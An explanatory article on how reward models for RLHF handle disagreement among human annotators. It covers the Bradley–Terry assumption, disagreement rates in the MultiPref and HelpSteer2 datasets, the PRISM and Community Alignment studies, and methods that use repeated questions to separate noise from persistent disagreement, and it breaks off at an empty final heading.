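# Human disagreement in reward modelling and the use of context to predict preferences

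## What does a reward model assume about the people who label its data?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. It is trained on people's choices between responses. Developers use its scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they define. For example, most people can say which of two explanations they prefer, though hardly anyone could write down a rule for a good explanation.

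People often disagree about which response is better, but a standard reward model gives each response a single score. Training therefore has to combine conflicting choices into one number, and the usual method makes an assumption about why people disagree.

RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it alongside instruction fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Many teams now use judgements from language models instead of people, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

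### From comparisons to a language model

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two candidate responses. A person called an annotator, often a paid contractor, compares the responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of several language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One response names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change and a suggestion to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response.

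*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later language models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking saves time because an ordering of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used its scores to train the language model further.

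Annotation forms often ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response to the other. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that don't allow ties. But developers commonly keep only which response the annotator preferred.

Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The input is the prompt and one response, with no information about the annotator or about the purpose of the request beyond what the prompt states. Annotators have little more information than this. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and the contractors could not see the setting in which anyone would read the answer.

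In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Unchecked, this process can end in responses that exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the language model they started with. They maximise

expected score − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

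where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' probabilities for responses differ, and τ sets the weight of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, omits the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. The problem of conflicting choices remains because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the method still relies on a single underlying score for each response and on the same formula linking scores to choices.

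### One set of scores, plus chance

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Writing d for the score of A minus the score of B,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option has a 73% chance, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because only the gaps matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to deep neural networks by training simulated robots and players of Atari games. It compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings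 gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other.

Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison, the quantity to reduce is

loss = −log P(winner preferred to loser) = log(1 + e^(−d))

with d now the winner's score minus the loser's. If the reward model puts the winner ahead by 1, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If it puts the winner behind by 1, the comparison adds 1.31.

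The Bradley–Terry formula treats an annotator's choice as partly random. In its standard derivation, the annotator's impression of a response equals the response's score plus a random error, and the annotator picks whichever response makes the better impression. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents reward learning this way, as fitting one latent reward per response under random noise.

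The derivation does not distinguish between annotators. It uses the same scores for everyone and treats any disagreement between two people as the result of random error. Liu and colleagues call this an assumption of homogeneous feedback, meaning that comparisons follow the same probability model regardless of who labels them.

A single Bradley–Terry formula cannot describe two groups with opposite tastes. If one group puts A ahead of B by 3 and another puts B ahead of A by 3, describing both takes two values of d with opposite signs, but the formula has only one. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) addresses this by giving each type of person a separate reward function with its own Bradley–Terry formula, whereas standard training merges them all into one.

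Some researchers have tried a smaller change, giving each annotator a reliability parameter β so that the probability of preferring A is the logistic function of β × d. A large β means the annotator's choices follow the scores closely, and a β near zero means they choose almost at random. This accounts for careless annotators. But as long as β is positive, the model still predicts that every annotator leans towards the same response, so a careful annotator with unusual taste will tend to get a low β, as if they shared the usual taste but chose carelessly.

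Christiano and colleagues explicitly allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference between the options. That was a reasonable assumption for their task, in which contractors read a short description of the goal and then compared clips of one or two seconds. It is less obviously right when annotators compare a chatbot's answers to a personal question.

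In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the wider assumptions behind RLHF: that each person has a preference about the response, that the annotation task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They accept that these assumptions are a fair approximation when one response is clearly better, which would include the question about the South African president. They doubt that the assumptions hold for judgements such as political neutrality or emotional support, where some annotators may have no settled preference.

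### Three votes against two

Suppose five annotators compare A and B, and three choose A and two choose B. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual practice is to keep only the majority label. A then enters the training data as the winner, just as it would after a vote of five to none. For this pair alone, the loss keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.05 at a gap of 3, so no finite gap minimises it. Only the other pairs and the limits that developers place on training keep the scores from drifting further apart.

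Developers can instead keep all five labels. The loss for the pair becomes

3 × log(1 + e^(−d)) + 2 × log(1 + e^(d))

which is lowest where the predicted chance of preferring A equals the observed share of 60%. The corresponding gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. This is a more accurate record of the vote, but at least two quite different situations produce it. Perhaps all five annotators lean weakly towards A and each would choose it six times in ten, in which case the two dissenters simply landed on the other side this time. Or perhaps three firmly prefer A, two firmly prefer B, and all five would answer the same way tomorrow. Neither the majority label nor the 60% shows whether the two dissenters erred or wanted something else.

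Collecting more pairwise comparisons may not show how annotators differ. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that each annotator has their own utilities, and describes the standard procedure as fitting one score to their average probability of preferring each response. Different patterns of preference among annotators can produce the same average. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a formal result that when annotators differ, pairwise preferences alone do not identify the distribution of preferences, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses.

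Comparisons often have fewer than five votes. For reasons of cost, most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were each labelled by a single contractor, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If 60% of possible annotators would choose A over B and developers ask one of them at random, the label will favour A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%, and in neither case will it show that annotators disagree.

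The last stage of training can also magnify a modest gap. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution of the maximisation described above, in which the ideal language model multiplies the starting odds between two responses by e^(d/τ). Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often, and the gap is the 0.41 from the vote. With τ at 1, the trained model produces A and B in the proportion 60 to 40, matching the annotators' vote. With τ at 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and users who share the dissenters' taste will almost never receive B.

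### What the input leaves out

Zhang and colleagues discuss a prompt from a user who has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asks for an explanation. One response presents the thought experiment as a criticism of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. The other presents it as an example of the seemingly absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. An expert might well prefer the first and a beginner the second, and neither would be mistaken. The reward model receives the same prompt and responses whichever of them is judging, so it cannot give different scores for the two readers.

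The reader's expertise is an instance of hidden context, which is anything that affects a preference but is missing from the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term and uses it broadly. It covers who the annotator is, as well as momentary lapses and random misjudgements. It also covers the criteria behind each comparison, when developers merge comparisons made for helpfulness with those made for harmlessness without recording which was which. Knowing that hidden context caused a disagreement is therefore not enough to decide whether the disagreement is worth keeping.

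In their main example, a company builds a chatbot to help school students with university admissions, and asks its users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80% of the users come from high-income families, most of the feedback will favour other content, and RLHF will train the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while the students who needed the grant to afford university lose a great deal. The example is hypothetical, but the same problem can arise whenever one group dominates the annotators and the data omits the variable that explains why preferences differ, which here is income.

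Merging the votes is thus a choice about whose preferences count, even when nobody makes it deliberately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws on social choice, the theory of collective decisions, to argue that the score produced from pooled comparisons depends on how developers sampled people and combined their labels, and that there is no neutral "human preference" behind it. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that, under hidden context, standard training follows a voting rule called the Borda count.

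Hidden context can also come from ambiguous instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The three could share the same values and still disagree about a response, in which case the remedy would be a clearer question rather than a model tailored to each annotator.

The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book still lists as an open question whether to treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as signal. Developers can respond to this disagreement in three broad ways, and each depends on an assumption that experiments can check.

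Dataset builders can remove disagreement by keeping only the majority label or by discarding contested pairs, which makes sense to the extent that dissenting labels are mistakes. The original public release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, left out the samples on which annotators disagreed most.

A distributional reward model can represent disagreement among annotators by predicting a spread of scores or votes instead of one score. For example, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a model that gives each response both a mean and a standard deviation. Such a model could in principle distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the annotators love and half dislike. This requires the text of the prompt and response to contain enough information to predict where people will disagree. Even a perfect prediction of the disagreement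 would not show which person prefers which response.

Developers can also try to explain the disagreement by adding the missing information to the input. This may be task context, which is stated information about the purpose of a request or the criteria for a good answer, or user context, which is information about the person judging. Ouyang and colleagues already suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups, and added that somebody would still have to decide which groups. In the Schrödinger's cat example, one line about the reader's background might separate a three-to-two vote into two groups that each agree, but only if background divided the annotators and the reward model uses the line.

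## How often do annotators disagree, and about what?

Researchers need several people's judgements of the same pair of responses, and a record of each vote, to measure disagreement. Many public datasets lack one or the other. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had published only combined labels. Most of the prompts in both datasets came from real conversations with chatbots.

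### Counting contested pairs

MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs, each with labels from four annotators. Annotators could choose either response or call a tie, and if they chose a response, they marked it as slightly or significantly better. The 189 annotators worked through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and labelled about 225 pairs each.

HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 response pairs, each rated by three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000 contractors in the United States. Annotators read both responses and scored the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5, rather than choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences, counting a one-point difference as a slight preference and a difference of two or more points as a significant one.

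A pair counts as having diverging preferences if annotators prefer opposite responses and at least one preference is more than slight. For example, if three annotators slightly prefer A, the pair counts if a fourth finds B significantly better, but not if the fourth only slightly prefers B. By this rule, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 have diverging preferences.

The order of the two datasets reverses for the sharpest disagreements, where one annotator finds A significantly better and another finds B significantly better. These make up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The two projects used different prompts, annotators and forms, so it is hard to say what caused either difference.

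The share of contested pairs also depends on how many people vote on each pair. Suppose everyone has the same taste, but each annotator independently picks the wrong response one time in ten. Four annotators would all choose the same response on about 66% of pairs (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) and split on the other 34%. Five annotators would split on 41%. This calculation ignores ties and the strength of preferences, so it doesn't estimate the error rate in MultiPref. But it does show that a figure like 39% is not, on its own, evidence that people want different things.

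Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for luck. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors is less impressive than it looks. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which in this case gives 0.23 / 0.50, or 0.46. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

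Zhang and colleagues report a version of kappa for ordered labels, which weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. On MultiPref's five-point scale, two annotators who significantly prefer opposite responses are four steps apart, so their disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-step gap. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This means the average squared distance between two annotators' labels was nearly three-quarters of what chance would produce in MultiPref, and about three-fifths in HelpSteer2. Both values are low, though they are not directly comparable with the 0.46 above.

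### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see how well they agreed on the causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
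| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, garbled output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have more than one cause of disagreement. For example, a pair with a long list under headings and a short paragraph can count under both verbosity and format. The refusal rows probably overlap too, since two concern the reason for a refusal and two concern what the annotator was comparing.

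Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One example is a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the second says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Earlier research found that annotators favour longer responses on average. Zhang and colleagues add that individuals often want different amounts of detail, which an average hides.

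When a request is underspecified, the two responses can follow different but reasonable readings of it. For example, a user writes, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response is written as a server introducing itself and describing its virtues. The other shows the program's command prompt, ready for input. A programmer who wanted to practise commands would have no use for the first response, but the request allows it.

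The refusal rows differ most between the datasets. In one MultiPref example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejects the idea while the other begins to list some. Such cases are common in MultiPref partly because it includes prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to study harmful requests. HelpSteer2 has no disagreements in the safety row. The frequencies therefore reflect which prompts a dataset's creators chose, as well as what people tend to disagree about.

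The last class covers errors in the responses. One user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. A response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. An annotator who knows number theory will mark this down, but others may find it convincing.

### Is it mostly taste?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences rather than their mistakes. They report that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. This conclusion matters because the Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as random error.

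The evidence for the causes of disagreement is indirect, because the researchers inferred them by reading the pairs. They did not ask annotators for their reasons or have anyone judge the same pair twice. Two responses to almost any prompt will differ in length or layout, and a reader looking for a cause will find these differences whether or not they affected anyone's choice. A comparison with uncontested pairs would help, but the published frequencies cover only the contested ones. If one response is much longer than the other just as often when all four annotators agree, length explains little about why they disagree.

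A second difficulty is that researchers can't see an annotator's mistake in the text. The "errors" class covers errors in the responses, and the list has no category for an annotator who misread the question or clicked the wrong button. A researcher would have to classify such a case by some visible difference between the responses, such as verbosity. Even if careless annotation was common, this method could hardly have detected that.

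Some of the listed causes are not matters of taste either. The annotators who disagreed about the PostgreSQL server may have had the same tastes but imagined different users. Someone who chose the response about the Sieve of Eratosthenes presumably wanted a correct answer and didn't notice that this one was wrong. About a quarter of the contested pairs in HelpSteer2 involve errors of this kind, although many of those disagreements may also have other causes.

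The researchers' own labels agree fairly well. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when a match required exactly the same set of causes, and a related measure that gives credit for partial overlap was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. But the samples are small. Even with 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the ranking of causes below verbosity is uncertain.

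The taxonomy is good evidence that contested pairs usually contain something reasonable people could disagree about, but weaker evidence that this is what the annotators disagreed about. Asking the same annotators to judge the pairs again would test this more directly.

### Who disagrees with whom

If people's tastes differ systematically, the same differences between people should also recur across many conversations. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked each judgement to a detailed profile of the person who made it. In late 2023 they used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English-speaking participants born in 75 countries. The sample includes groups that roughly match the British and US censuses, but overall it leans towards White, Western and educated people.

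Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked each of them to hold six conversations: two about anything, two related to their values, and two about something people in their community would disagree on. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was converted into a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines about what makes a good response. They also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so verbosity should matter much less here than in MultiPref.

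No model came close to being everyone's first choice. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared alongside three others. Random choice would give 25%, so participants did share some preferences.

The rankings also varied with where participants came from. Relative to their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise from small samples. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, regardless of background, almost any of the top ten models could rank well. Most of the regions also contain only a few countries.

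Participants also wrote their own prompts, which complicates comparisons between groups. If older people ask more about elections and travel, as they did in PRISM, and one model handles those subjects badly, older people will appear to dislike that model. Kirk and colleagues tested whether participants' backgrounds predicted their topics, after accounting for the type of conversation. About 11% of the relationships were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and participants in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans.

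Most topics attracted a mixture of people. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences still differed within such groups of near-identical prompts. This makes it less likely that topic explains all of these differences, but each conversation used its own selection of models, so participants may have been judging different replies.

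The differences between groups were large enough to affect which model a developer would choose. In one simulation, Kirk and colleagues selected the model that a panel of 100 people from the American sample rated highest on average, then calculated how satisfied everyone else would be with it. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by representative panels. All-White panels chose models that suited the population slightly better on average than those chosen by representative panels, but suited participants who were not White less well.

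The profiles do not make it obvious why a participant gave a particular rating. Kirk and colleagues tested whether simple features of the replies explained the scores. Longer replies and numbered lists raised scores. Refusals lowered them, and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them by a smaller amount. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The analysis looked for features that everyone likes or dislikes, so the effects of a feature that pleases some people and annoys others would largely cancel out. It does not show how well a participant's profile predicts their choices.

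### What people say they want

The PRISM survey also asked participants to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and to describe in their own words the traits it should have. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed all 1,500 answers. One researcher marked which values each answer requested or rejected, using a list adapted from earlier work on human values. A second independently marked a tenth of the answers. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.49, so the counts for each value are approximate.

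Truthfulness was by far the most common request, appearing in 49% of the answers, followed by a broad category that included friendliness and emotional support, at 23%. Participants who did not mention truthfulness may still care about it, since the answers averaged 40 words and people may leave out what they take for granted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the answers as "top of mind" preferences for this reason.

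Requests that contradict each other are better evidence of disagreement. About 15% of participants mentioned whether an AI system should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not, with the rest undecided or mixed. Some asked for warmth and natural conversation, while others found a humanlike AI creepy or worried that it would replace human relationships. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% were against, often because they regarded the restrictions as censorship. These minorities are small, at 76 and 38 of the 1,500 participants, but the survey did not ask about either subject directly.

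People can also use the same word for different preferences. Most participants who wanted truthfulness simply asked for facts or accuracy, but those who said more differed in what they meant. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them draw the conclusion, others wanted it to rely on expert consensus or peer-reviewed research, and a few wanted it to state unpopular views that they believed others were suppressing. On a contested medical question, the last two groups might well choose opposite responses.

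Other requests were conditional. Participants wrote that a model should avoid abusive language unless the user asks for it, or that it should behave differently for work than for storytelling. A person with a rule like this may prefer a formal response in one conversation and a playful one in the next. If the reward model's input left out the setting, the two choices would appear inconsistent.

The researchers also looked for patterns by background. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for friendliness or support, and people with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tested many combinations without prior hypotheses, so they present these results as suggestions for later studies. Even where the differences were clearest, people within each group varied widely.

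People do not always choose what they ask for in a survey. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. Only 12 replies made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the participant had chosen the reply with the most errors. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities that participants called important in the survey and the reasons they gave after each conversation. A choice between two replies is therefore an imperfect record of what someone wants, even when they know what they want and can say so.

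### When the responses are too alike

Annotators can express a preference only if the responses they see differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of producing responses hides some of the largest differences between people. In its example, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on religious faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, the data cannot show that anybody wanted a religious one.

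To find out whether such preferences are common, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, using nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help with a wedding toast, in a local language. Each prompt came with four responses: the default answer from Meta's model Llama 3.3, and three that the researchers selected to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them.

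Most of the prompts used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy and tolerance. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1, excluding choices of the default response, and averaged each participant's scores.

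Participants in all five countries spread widely around the balanced position, but the distributions looked much alike from country to country. These dimensions explain considerable differences between countries in the World Values Survey, but not here. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that this may be because the requests were everyday ones, whereas the original survey covers subjects such as abortion and the importance of God. If they are right, knowing a person's country would help little in predicting which of these responses that person prefers.

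The spread within countries should be interpreted with more caution. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each participant saw about seven prompts on each. Removing the default responses leaves an average of roughly three to five choices per person on each dimension. If people picked at random, their averages would also centre on the balanced position, and would vary a good deal with so few choices. Part of the spread may therefore come from chance rather than settled values.

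Americans chose the default response 61% of the time, compared with 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The gap could reflect values, since the default tended to express secular-rational or self-expression values. It could also reflect style, since the researchers produced the default differently from the other responses, or the quality of the text in each language, since most participants outside the United States read a translation.

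The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used GPT-4o as an automated judge of the values in their answers. In English, nearly all the answers fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. When a model produced four responses to a prompt by independent random sampling, the usual method, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one that expressed survival values. Asking a model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

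Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the prompts from PRISM to test whether this affects training. They replaced the participants' choices with those of an automated judge that always favoured one end of a value dimension, which removed disagreement between annotators, and trained models on the judge's choices. They then measured how often the judge rated the trained model's answers as closer to the chosen value than the original model's, with 50% meaning no change.

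A small Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation scored between 53% and 63%, depending on the value, with the original PRISM responses, and between 70% and 96% with the more varied ones. The original responses came from 21 models, so drawing on many models had not provided enough variety. PRISM's 50-word limit does not seem to explain the weak results, because independent samples from a single Llama model, without that limit, gave similarly weak results for three of the four values.

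This makes it harder to say how often people disagree. The 39% for MultiPref and the 24% for HelpSteer2 are disagreement rates for particular prompts and responses. When two responses express the same values, comparing them can't reveal disagreement about values, so any disagreement will be about length, layout and accuracy. That may be one reason why style is so prominent among the ten causes.

In 2025, Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the more varied method to build a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and about two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM has one person per prompt. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. Researchers could use these explanations to check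 whether people who disagree about a pair give reasons like the ones Zhang and colleagues inferred from the text.

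## Can noise be told apart from real disagreement?

As calculated earlier, four annotators who share the same taste but each err 10% of the time will split on about 34% of preference pairs. If nobody makes mistakes but 10% of people firmly prefer the less popular response, four annotators picked at random will also split about 34% of the time, so we cannot tell from the votes alone which population produced them.

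Asking annotators the same question again could separate noise from real disagreement. Response noise is the variation that appears when the same person judges the same pair again, while persistent disagreement is the difference between people that remains when each of them answers again. Annotators who err at random 10% of the time would contradict their own earlier answer on 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), while annotators with firm tastes would never contradict themselves. A disagreement rate mixes response noise with persistent disagreement, and few preference datasets contain the repeated questions needed to separate them.

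### Three explanations for an even vote

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out what votes can and cannot reveal about a single preference pair. They allow a person to prefer A, prefer B, or have no strict preference, and they describe the pair with three quantities:

- Average preference (μ) is the share of people who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. It runs from −1 to 1.
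- Persistent disagreement (τ) measures how much people's leanings differ. A person's leaning is their own chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B, and τ is the variance of these leanings across people. It is 0 when everyone has the same leaning and 1 when half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- The share with no strict preference (α) covers ties, refusals, indecision and responses that a person finds impossible to compare.

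Many annotation forms offer only A and B, so people without a preference have to pick something. Saravanan and colleagues assume that they toss a fair coin. The share of votes for A is then (1 + μ) / 2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so an even vote shows that μ is 0 and nothing more. At least three very different populations would produce it:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | People choose "no preference" if they can |
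|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, and is as likely to prefer A as B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

An uneven vote narrows the possibilities only a little. In general, α cannot exceed 1 − |μ|, and τ cannot exceed 1 − α − μ², so the vote determines both values only when the population is unanimous. After a vote of 60% to 40%, μ is 0.2, and the share with no preference could be anything from 0 to 80%. If that share is 0, persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.96.

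Collecting more votes of the same kind does not help separate noise from real disagreement, because it only makes the estimate of μ more precise. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if two explanations predict the same vote, any test that uses only the votes will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. The proof does not assume the Bradley–Terry model or any other way of scoring responses, so a better reward model would not remove this limit.

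The theorem assumes anonymous votes. When a dataset records who cast each vote, researchers can also look for patterns across pairs. An annotator who picks the shorter response in 200 comparisons out of 225 probably has a stable taste for brevity, even if they never judged the same pair twice. But this inference depends on choosing a feature that matters to the annotator, and it is of little use for a pair where that feature is the same in both responses. Asking the same annotator the same question again avoids both problems.

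### Asking the same person twice

To see why repeats reveal persistent disagreement, count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and multiply two answers together. The product is +1 if they match and −1 if they conflict. For two answers from one person with leaning m, the average product is m². Averaging over everyone gives the mean of the squared leanings. For two answers from different people, the average product is the square of the mean leaning, μ². The mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance, which is τ. In terms of disagreement rates, this becomes

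τ = 2 × (disagreement between different people − disagreement between one person's two answers)

For example, if different people disagree 42% of the time and the same person gives conflicting answers 20% of the time, then

τ = 2 × (0.42 − 0.20) = 0.44

If two people disagree 42% of the time, that corresponds to a 70% to 30% vote, for which τ can be at most 0.84. Persistent disagreement here is therefore about half as large as it could be.

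The figure does not show how many people prefer B. In one population that fits these numbers, about 76% of people favour A, 24% favour B, and each picks their favourite 89% of the time. In another, 50% always choose A, 10% always choose B, and the other 40% choose at random. Both populations produce the same vote split, the same rate of self-contradiction and the same τ, although the group that favours B is more than twice as large in the first. Persistent disagreement can also be positive when nobody favours B. If half the people always choose A and the rest choose at random, τ is 0.25, because some people have a firm preference and others have none.

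Offering a "no preference" option measures α directly. In the population where 40% choose at random, it would show whether those people are indifferent or really do change their minds. Repeating questions cannot show this, because indifferent and wavering people contradict themselves equally often. Repeats are still needed to distinguish wavering people from people who firmly disagree with each other, since both groups would pick a side even if they could answer "no preference". Measuring all three quantities therefore requires both the option and the repeats.

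### A rule for contested pairs

Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a rule for what to do with each pair. The developer sets one threshold for α and another for τ, then works through the following steps:

1. If α is above its threshold, collect more detailed feedback or leave the pair undecided.
2. Otherwise, if τ is above its threshold, personalise, which means learning different preferences for different people.
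3. Otherwise, denoise, which means treating the dissenting votes as error.

The check on α comes first as a precaution, because if many people had no preference to begin with, it would be premature either to average their votes or to tailor a model to them. In the worked example, a developer who set a threshold of 0.15 for each quantity would personalise, provided no more than 15% of people had no preference. The developer has to choose the thresholds by weighing the harm of ignoring a real difference against the harm of catering to an imaginary one, since the theorem does not provide them.

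The researchers tested the rule only on simulated annotators. They created pairs that called for each of the three actions and gave all three groups the same distribution of votes. With votes alone, the rule did little better than chance. Adding repeats let it identify the pairs that called for personalisation, and adding a "no preference" option let it identify those that called for more feedback. It needed both to identify all three groups reliably. The simulation followed the theory's assumptions, so it confirms the mathematics but does not show that real annotators behave this way.

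The rule also needs far more data than developers usually collect. MultiPref has only four votes per pair, while the simulation used 512, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with a "no preference" option. The formal guarantee of reaching the right decision on one pair with 95% confidence requires about 36,000 votes and 9,000 repeats, at the distances from the thresholds used in the simulation, although this is a worst-case bound.

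A dataset builder could still use the formula for averages. If one person judges each pair twice and another person judges it once, the gap between how often the two people disagree and how often the first person changes their answer, averaged over several thousand pairs, gives the average persistent disagreement. This would show how much of the disagreement in a dataset is stable, though not on which pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a task of 10,000 labels, at $0.50 each, would add only $250 to a budget of $5,000. But each item in their example has only one annotator, so the repeats would measure response noise, and the formula would also need different people to judge the same pairs.

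### When repeats mislead

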